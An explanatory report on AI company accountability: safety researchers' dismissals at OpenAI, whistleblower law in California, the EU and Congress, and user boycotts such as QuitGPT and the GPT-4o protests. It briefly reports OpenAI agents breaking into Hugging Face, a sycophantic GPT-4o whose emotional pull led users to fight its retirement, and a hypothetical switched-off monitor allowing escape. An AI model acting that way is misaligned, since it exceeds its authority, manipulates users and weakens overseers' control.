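Two months before the letter, Google had fired more employees over a protest than any AI company had before. On 16 April 2024 staff held sit-ins at its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. In Sunnyvale they occupied the office of Google Cloud's chief executive. The police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all by the organisers' count.

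Google said the protesters had stopped colleagues from working, and that it had confirmed everyone it dismissed was personally involved in the disruption. The organisers said some of those dismissed had only been standing nearby. Several of the dismissed workers took the case to the National Labor Relations Board.

Occupying an executive's office is different from signing a petition, and a company can punish employees for it without punishing them for their opinions. Still, if the organisers are right about the bystanders, employees had reason to think that even being seen near a protest was dangerous. The dismissals may be one reason so many signatories of the 2026 letter on classified work stayed anonymous.

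Ryan Beiermeister's case is harder to interpret because she was one of OpenAI's top safety executives and objected through ordinary channels. She opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT, and she raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI dismissed her within weeks, in January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee. She told The Wall Street Journal that this was "absolutely false", according to CNN, while OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

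The timing is suspicious, but it would look the same if OpenAI had received an honest complaint about her that month. Judging between the two accounts would require seeing the complaint, the evidence for it, and how OpenAI treated other executives accused of similar conduct, none of which is public. Her former colleagues probably know little more than newspaper readers do when they have to decide whether to object to the next launch.

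### Three safety researchers leave OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. A week later, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, responding to what they had heard about the reasons for their dismissal.

All three described OpenAI's stated mission as "central to our lives". Korbak had co-written the company's safety strategy. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. According to the letter, she also coined the term "pacing", which Altman and others had taken up. Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour. He and Korbak had also helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer.

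OpenAI's general explanation was that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI has not published the details, so its account of each allegation is much shorter than the researchers'.

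Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the break-in. He says OpenAI's head of safety told him he had lost the company's trust, and the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR. By his account, nobody told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. The letter argues that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was making up the rules for it along the way, and that he tried to follow the rules that existed. OpenAI maintains that its policies were clear. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company's comments to Fortune did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

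Balesni was working with people at other companies on joint commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. Researchers can currently learn a good deal about what a model is doing from its written reasoning, and they worry that new designs will prevent this. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He says that he never shared any, that he removed sensitive details from documents before sending them out, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work. OpenAI's public answer is again that he mishandled sensitive information.

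Wang was accused of reading an executive's email. She says she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, and could not remove it herself. The executive's messages appeared alongside her own in her inbox. She says she opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI has not publicly said which part of this it disputes.

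The three also denied two rumours. One was that they had told The Information, a technology news site, about a design that might make OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They wrote that the site's article had damaged their attempts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. The other rumour concerned a board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them. OpenAI has not publicly made either accusation.

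Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a rule while doing safety work in good faith, and a company can enforce a rule against people it finds inconvenient after ignoring the same conduct in others. The most useful evidence would be the written policies in effect in August and September, and whether colleagues who behaved similarly kept their jobs.

### How a dismissal can silence other people

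The letter was mostly about the people still at OpenAI. It said that if conduct considered normal a month earlier could now get someone dismissed, everyone was "left guessing where the line is". Wang wrote on X that colleagues who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

Suppose a researcher has $2 million in unvested shares and talks to outside evaluators 20 times a month. If she thinks each conversation has a one in 100,000 chance of getting her dismissed, its expected cost is $20, and she barely thinks about it. If her colleagues' dismissals raise her estimate to one in 1,000, the expected cost rises to $2,000 per conversation, or $40,000 a month. She will probably keep the few conversations that seem essential and drop the rest, including casual ones in which an evaluator might have learned something unexpected.

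The effect is the same whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Even if all three seriously mishandled secrets, a colleague who does not know what they did cannot tell which of her own conversations are safe. A detailed explanation would reassure her, but a company may have legal reasons not to publish accusations against named people. It could still write clearer rules for working with outsiders, as the letter requested.

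OpenAI rejected the charge. According to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The evidence of fear comes mainly from the three researchers, who had an interest in presenting their dismissal as a threat to everyone. But frightened employees do not usually give interviews, so we can infer little from the lack of other witnesses.

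Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-regulation. His view was predictable, since he runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

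### What happened to the outside evaluators

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, or to back away from Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI did not drop METR, which was among the four organisations that signed agreements in November. Mowshowitz also quotes a preliminary plan for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring systems.

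The access is much narrower than an employee's. Apollo Research may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

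Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to redact other non-public information.

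There are some real protections, though. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will report which requests the company refused, and can take disputes directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

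*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given METR employee-level access to its internal systems by mid-October, so fuller access was evidently possible. This does not prove that the dismissals narrowed OpenAI's terms, because OpenAI's lawyers and security staff might have insisted on the same limits anyway once they had to turn a post on X into a contract. But the limits on talking to staff do make the fear described in the letter more damaging, since an evaluator who cannot read Slack depends on employees to say what is wrong.

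### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for certain disclosures. Most protect reports of lawbreaking, but "A Right to Warn" complained that the risks its signatories feared were not yet illegal.

California went further with SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025. It protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

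Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can use this protection. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, courts may have to decide which employees qualify. The law leaves out contractors, although early drafts included them, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

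Another part of SB 53, which matters more for stated values, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Breaking a published safety promise can therefore break the law, and California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports the breach to the authorities. Someone who joined because of the framework can help enforce it. The company can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish its reasons when it makes a material change.

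If a dismissed employee shows that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when it decides whether to do so (FindLaw, 2026). The state's fine is only $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the law's threshold for a large company, takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes, so a lawsuit for damages would be a stronger deterrent.

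The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects people who report breaches of EU law. Since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered the AI Act. As Koivula and Koch explain, it protects not only employees but also contractors, suppliers, job applicants, former staff, and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It applies only when the work relationship falls under EU law, so it does not protect a researcher in San Francisco with a Californian contract.

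She could report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who she is. Officials must say within 14 working days whether they can handle the case, and they normally report on their actions within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. If nobody acts adequately, or if the danger is imminent, the Directive can also protect her when she goes public, though member states have implemented this protection unevenly.

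The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover the most dangers of the three. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect anyone who reports a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also cover security weaknesses that could let someone steal an advanced system. No contract could waive these rights. But the bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

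| | California, SB 53 | EU Directive and AI Act | Proposed US Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees with safety duties; all employees for breaches of law | Employees, contractors, suppliers, applicants, former staff, some relatives | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Which dangers | Catastrophic risks above a high threshold; breaches of law, including SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU law | Breaches of federal law; substantial and specific dangers; security weaknesses |
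| Which channels | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, internal channel | Internal channel, public authorities; the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
| Which remedies | Damages, legal fees, court orders during the case, $10,000 fine | Reinstatement and back pay; more in some countries | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

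Beiermeister's objection shows how much the definitions matter. Harm to children from sexual content is serious, but it is not among the catastrophic risks SB 53 lists, so that part of the law would not have helped her. She would have needed to report a breach of some law. The proposed Act might have covered her if she could show that OpenAI had failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public health or safety.

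An engineer who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months would get $1.2 million in double back pay, plus interest. But if she also lost $5 million in unvested shares, she would still be far worse off unless the court included the shares in her damages or she got her old job back with its equity.

### Telling an outside evaluator

Suppose an engineer in California discovers that her company switches off a monitoring system during some internal training runs to save computing power. No law forbids this, and the company's published framework does not mention it. She reasonably believes that a model could escape control without anyone noticing. She tells an outside evaluator working in the building, and the company fires her for sharing confidential information.

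SB 53 might cover both the danger and her job, but it doesn't cover disclosures to the evaluator. The law lists only the attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over her, and colleagues with the power to investigate, so her disclosure is probably unprotected. If she had also told the attorney general, that report would be protected, but the company could argue that it dismissed her for talking to the evaluator. Korbak says he was dismissed because of his contact with METR, and he would face much the same problem if he relied on SB 53.

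If she worked in Dublin on an Irish contract, the main obstacle would be that the practice is lawful. The Directive would protect her if she had reasonable grounds to think it broke the AI Act, even if she was wrong. But Koivula and Koch warn that it is unclear whether risks from purely internal use of a model count. She would also have gone to the wrong person, unless the company had appointed the evaluator to run its internal reporting channel, which the Directive permits.

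The proposed US Act covers dangers as well as offences, so an employee could report a danger even if it was lawful. The people she could report to include someone "working for the employer" who she reasonably believes has authority to investigate. An evaluator hired by the company might fit that description. That would be harder to argue for Transluce's staff, who take no money from OpenAI, so the employee could lose protection because of the same independence that makes an evaluator trustworthy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, wants Congress to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. That might not help her either, because a private conversation with an evaluator is not clearly public disclosure.

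An employee would be safer taking a concern to the attorney general than to an outside evaluator. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and his office may lack anyone who understands training runs. An evaluator would understand the concern at once, so legislators could add qualified outside evaluators to the list of people an employee may tell.

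They would also have to deal with the evaluators' contracts. Under the terms Apollo described, if the engineer worked at OpenAI and was not on the approved list, the assessors would have to involve the company before she could explain what she had found.

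## Do users leave over broken promises, and does it matter?

Users risk less than employees when they object to a broken promise. An engineer who reports a danger to the wrong person can lose her job and her shares, while a ChatGPT subscriber who thinks OpenAI has broken its word can cancel a $20-a-month plan in a few minutes and say why in public. If enough users did this whenever a company broke a safety promise, they could discipline it without a union, a pledge or a whistleblower law.

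### How easily users can leave

Rival chatbots are close substitutes. Frommer (2026) writes in *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* that ChatGPT and Claude "look like the same product". A subscriber can stop paying for either at the end of a month. Switching has also become easier because Anthropic now lets new users import what another assistant has remembered about them. The American Bazaar reports that Sensor Tower, which estimates how many people use each app, found users increasingly willing to switch.

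*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by a quarter. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor and 15% would give up AI tools. With so few respondents, the true share who would switch could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 30%. But even 11% would worry most companies, and the increase is only about $5 a month.

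### Why most of them stay

Most users pay nothing. OpenAI had about 50 million paying consumers among 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. When a non-paying user leaves, OpenAI loses at most a little advertising revenue and saves the computing power they would have used.

Users who do pay have reasons to stay. A subscriber who has spent two years teaching ChatGPT about her work would have to teach another assistant, and an import feature may not carry over everything she has learned about getting good answers. Office workers often have no choice because their employers pick the software, and Willison notes that business customers tend to sign year-long contracts. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out that even a determined boycotter can't avoid the AI built into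 search engines, email, banking and phones.

The biggest obstacle is that users can't see most safety failures. In Hirschman's account, customers leave because they notice that a product has become worse, but a model released without a safety test may answer questions just as well as one that passed it. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) examined how Reddit users responded to new models and found only one Claude release that they received badly. One of the two main complaints was about a new weekly usage limit, which heavy users would notice quickly.

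Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 subscribers would leave if they learned it had skipped a safety test, but only one in 20 of them finds out, so the company loses only 15. Users depend on employees and journalists to tell them about broken promises, so a company that frightens its staff into silence also loses fewer customers.

### QuitGPT and the Pentagon deal

QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel ChatGPT, began before OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, and its early complaints were mostly political. Resist and Unsubscribe, an allied campaign that ran in February 2026, recommended QuitGPT, saying that OpenAI was a major donor to Donald Trump and helped the immigration agency ICE. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a pro-Trump fund, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026).

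On the last weekend of February, OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal, hours after Anthropic had lost its own. The operator of QuitGPT's Instagram account told Axios that the account had gained about 10,000 followers (*Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). Axios also reported that the Pentagon had accepted limits from OpenAI that looked similar to Anthropic's. The objectors may have distrusted OpenAI's wording, as some analysts did, or simply preferred the company that stood up to the government.

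In early March the campaign claimed 1.5 million participants, according to Machine Herald's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Signs Pentagon Deal* (2026), an article written by an AI model. By June, Everything-PR put the campaign's total at 700,000 pledges to cancel. The earlier figure may have included people who took part in other ways, such as sharing a post, but neither figure measures actual cancellations.

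If all 700,000 had been paying customers and had kept their word, OpenAI would have lost 1.4% of its paying consumers. If only the same share of them had been paying as among ChatGPT users overall, it would have lost about 39,000 subscriptions, worth about $9 million a year at $20 a month.

Sensor Tower measured what people did with their phones that weekend. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published the firm's estimates for the United States:

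| Measure | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT one-star reviews, Saturday 28 February | Up 775% | Friday |
| ChatGPT uninstalls, Saturday | Up 295% | Friday |
| ChatGPT uninstalls, daily average to 3 March | Up 200% | Previous 30 days |
| ChatGPT downloads | Up 14% Friday, down 13% Saturday, down 5% Sunday | Day before |
| ChatGPT daily users, Saturday | Down 13% | Friday |
| ChatGPT daily users, after the weekend's fall | Down 2% | Previous week |
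| Claude downloads | Up 37% Friday, up 51% Saturday | Day before |
| Claude subscription revenue in the app | Up 28% Friday, up 25% Saturday | Day before |

The 295% figure that made the headlines means that almost four times as many Americans removed the app on Saturday as on Friday, but Lee does not say how many that was. For comparison, Lee gives an average of 9% over the previous month, which is the typical daily change in uninstalls, not the share of users who leave.

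For ChatGPT, the largest percentage changes were in the forms of protest that take the least effort. A one-star review takes seconds, and deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription. ChatGPT's daily users in the US were down only 2% from a week earlier, so much of Saturday's 13% drop was probably the usual weekend lull. Sunday's downloads were about 6% below Thursday's. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose 3% on Monday.

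Claude's figures changed much more. American downloads doubled in two days, and in-app subscription revenue rose by 60%. Claude also overtook ChatGPT in daily American downloads for the first time. Sensor Tower dates this to 2 March, while another firm, Appfigures, dates it to 28 February, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*.

Both sets of figures can be right because ChatGPT had far more users than Claude. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that ChatGPT had about 250 million daily mobile users worldwide. Lee puts its mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, which would give Claude about 4.2 million. If just 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60%.

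### Whether the shift lasted

The number of people paying for Claude kept growing after a spike in March, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Indagari, which analyses card payments by about 28 million American consumers, found that the number rose by roughly 75% between January and mid-May.

Much of this growth had other causes. Frommer dates the upturn in consumer spending on Claude to around the end of 2025, before the dispute with the Pentagon became public. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Claude popularity with paying consumers is skyrocketing* (2026) also credits new tools for programmers and office workers, as well as Super Bowl ads that mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT.

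Still, TechCrunch found that new sign-ups climbed most steeply between the first reports of the dispute in late January and 26 February, when Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI had not yet signed its deal, so these customers were not leaving ChatGPT in protest at that deal. Some may have been rewarding Anthropic, which was under attack from the American government. That would make this a buycott, meaning deliberate buying to support a company that others are attacking.

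Most of the new subscribers chose the $20 plan, which fits both people making a gesture and people trying out a product. In Frommer's card data, the average paying Claude customer spent $63 in March, against $22 for OpenAI's, which suggests that many wanted to use it heavily. Sina's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026) found a similar pattern in November, when Claude's app had about 8% as many users as ChatGPT's but a much larger share of the revenue.

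ChatGPT kept growing. TechCrunch reported in late March that OpenAI was still gaining paying subscribers rapidly. In May ChatGPT became the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Its weekly users rose from 900 million in February to 1.2 billion by November, according to ClawBeat's summary of an article in Big Technology. Several million people could still have left in protest without reducing these totals, because far more arrived.

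ChatGPT's market share fell from 50% in January to 46% at the end of May, according to The American Bazaar. But visits to ChatGPT's website had already fallen by almost 6% in December 2025, while visits to Google's Gemini rose by 28%, Fortune (2026) reported. The share figures also seem to count a person once for every assistant she uses. If 100 people use only ChatGPT and 50 of them start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to 67% even though nobody has left.

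Anyone who moved to Gemini to avoid military AI was soon disappointed, because Google signed its own Pentagon contract in April on looser terms. Hirschman had warned that customers can end up moving between equally unsatisfactory suppliers.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that Claude's surge shows Anthropic's mission and commercial interests may fit together better than critics had assumed. The surge does show that a company can win customers by keeping a promise when the whole country is watching. But Anthropic loosened its promise to pause dangerous development that same month, and Claude still reached the top of the App Store. Few of the new customers probably knew about the change, which appeared in a long policy document while the Pentagon dispute was front-page news.

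Businesses matter more to Anthropic than consumers do, and they don't seem to have left when the Pentagon blacklisted it. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026). Those figures can't show what customers thought of its principles, because demand for AI was growing fast anyway.

### Why a company might give in anyway

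Sam Altman apologised within days and promised to renegotiate parts of the contract, which is puzzling if OpenAI lost so few users. Research on older boycotts offers an explanation.

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied boycotts of American corporations that major national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of 144 companies, 53 (37%) conceded to the boycotters' demands. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, and this effect was stronger if their reputation had recently fallen. An earlier fall in sales made no significant difference, according to a summary in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*.

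Other estimates are lower. In another analysis by King, covering 133 boycotts of 177 companies, about a quarter won a concession, according to the Kellogg School of Management. Kellogg Insight reported a 22% success rate in a different sample of 210 boycotts. All these rates probably overstate how often boycotts succeed, because King's samples would have left out campaigns that no newspaper covered, and King found that media attention mattered most.

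*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) distinguishes between hurting a company by interfering with its income and hurting it by damaging its image through the press. The Kellogg School of Management reports that share prices fell by 0.5% on average when a boycott was announced, and by 0.7% for each further day of national coverage.

OpenAI had no public share price in March 2026, but investors valued it at $852 billion that spring. Half a percent of that is more than $4 billion, over 400 times the $9 million a year that QuitGPT's pledgers might have cost it in subscriptions. The calculation is crude because King studied ordinary listed companies, but it shows how a boycott could worry executives even if they hardly noticed the cancellations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was reporting damage to ChatGPT's reputation by 3 March, and OpenAI would soon start seeking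 stock-market investors.

Users therefore plausibly contributed to OpenAI's concession, though they were not the company's only critics. Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* reports King's suggestion that companies might do better to wait out a boycott, because the public can't follow any one controversy for long.

### The beans that Republicans bought

The best-measured recent boycott was of Goya, which sells Latin American food such as tinned beans and seasoning. In July 2020 its chief executive praised President Trump at the White House. Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters organised a "buycott", urging people to buy Goya products. Journalists expected the boycott to win, and of more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline, only 18 mentioned the buycott.

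*Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) used the shopping records of 33,486 households that had bought Goya products at least once in 2019 or 2020, and allowed for seasons, prices and the pandemic. Goya's sales rose by 22% in the two weeks after the remarks, and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties. Latino customers, the core of Goya's business, did not significantly reduce their purchases.

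The increase in Goya's sales had vanished after three weeks. A modest boycott effect lasted up to eight weeks in heavily Democratic counties, according to SciTechDaily, but neither side changed sales for long.

Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) attributes part of the result to the size of Goya's customer base. Only 7% of American households regularly bought Goya products, so few people could stop buying them, while any other shopper could start. ChatGPT, by contrast, had hundreds of millions of users who could leave. Claude, like Goya, benefited from having few users to lose and many more to gain.

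Unlike a tin of beans, a subscription also renews automatically. Goya's new customers had to choose the brand again on every shopping trip, and most soon went back to their usual one. Someone who subscribed to Claude in March to make a point would keep paying by default until they cancelled. The habit that makes a chatbot boycott hard to start can therefore also make a buycott last. The Next Web adds that ChatGPT was still keeping more of its new sign-ups than Claude was.

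Music streaming is a closer comparison because subscribers also build up a history with a service. Spotify gained subscribers despite a boycott that Tuchman studied, according to Kellogg Insight.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users were much more effective when OpenAI took away a model they loved. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's standard model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it from the model menu. Users protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

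The GPT-4o reversal meets the usual tests for discipline better than the Pentagon episode does. OpenAI had carried out its plan in public, then reversed it almost at once, with no obvious reason other than the protests. Restoring the model meant running an older system that OpenAI had wanted to retire. The protesters mainly complained rather than cancelled, because no competitor could sell them GPT-4o and cancelling would not have brought it back.

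These users were not holding OpenAI to a safety promise, though, and may have been pressing it to be less safe. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. It later listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance than with GPT-4o among the safety improvements in GPT-5. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) preserves a later post in which an OpenAI employee called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

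*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. In 402 of them (27%), people expressed a personal attachment to the model, such as companionship. Others had built their work around its habits and complained about losing it without warning. A business owner who needs a month to rewrite her prompts has a reasonable complaint that has little to do with emotional reliance.

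The attachment is still worrying. A researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) warned that a model tuned to respond warmly to people's emotions can influence them so much that they campaign against its removal. This can happen without anyone intending it. If users resist losing the models they find most comforting, companies will find those models harder to withdraw than others, regardless of which are riskier.

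OpenAI didn't give the protesters everything. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Users could keep GPT-4o but might lose it in the conversations for which some of them valued it most. Altman partly reversed direction in October, when he announced a new version of ChatGPT that would have a personality more like GPT-4o's and could act like a friend if the user wanted. He said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

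On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT after about two weeks' notice, and this time it didn't reverse the decision. Wu collected 61,846 posts about the model from August 2025 to the end of March 2026. In many of them, users asked for its return and for a say in how OpenAI changes and retires its models. They had won six more months with GPT-4o and some influence over the tone of its successors.

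### Grok and people who were never customers

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Grok posted many of the results publicly on X, Musk's social network. Amid public anger and warnings from several governments, xAI first responded by limiting image generation on X to paying subscribers.

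After governments issued warnings, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. The same day, X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The order of events suggests that regulators obtained the stronger restriction. Public complaints probably mattered too, because they brought the images to officials' attention, but complaining is different from leaving. Some paying customers were presumably making the images, and the company's first restriction would have kept them as customers.

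Boycotts are poorly suited to this sort of harm. A woman whose photograph somebody has altered can't protect herself by cancelling Grok, which she may never have used. Grok also had less than 5% of the market at the end of May, by Sensor Tower's estimate, so most people who were disgusted by it had no subscription to cancel. A catastrophe caused by AI would likewise harm people who had cancelled.

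### What people say and what they do

People's accounts of their own boycotts are unreliable. In research described by Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* (2019), those who believed they had boycotted a company bought no differently from people who did not support the boycott. What people say and what they do may also differ with AI. A pollster quoted in TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) said in October that people who call themselves anti-AI still use it.

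QuitGPT was still active in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described a youth-led campaign concerned about OpenAI's power and its plans to sell shares. On 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned, Marcus (2026) called for a boycott of AI expressly over catastrophic risk. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* argued that the leading companies were, by their own admission, doing something irreversible and dangerous without public consent.

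The days after Coxon's post were close to ideal for such a boycott. Yet ChatGPT had a record 61 billion sessions that month, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). It also gained about 200 million weekly users in the two months before November.

Users may still have taken the warning seriously. Those who believed Coxon might reasonably have thought that giving up a useful tool would not make them any safer, and Marcus was asking them to give up every chatbot, which is harder than switching between them. QuitGPT's organisers have said that the most effective boycotts in history were narrow and easy. Users who want to reward caution also need to know which company is the most careful, and in September people at the company with the best reputation for safety were among those raising the alarm.

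The *Beyond Benchmarks* survey measured what people say they would do if the price rose, so it can't settle how much they care about safety. An experiment could come closer. Researchers could recruit several thousand subscribers and randomly split them into three equal groups. They could tell one group about a documented broken safety promise, tell another about a coming price rise of $5 a month, and tell the third nothing. They could then use card records to compare how many people in each group cancelled over the next three months, which would show whether a broken promise matters to users as much as the price rise.
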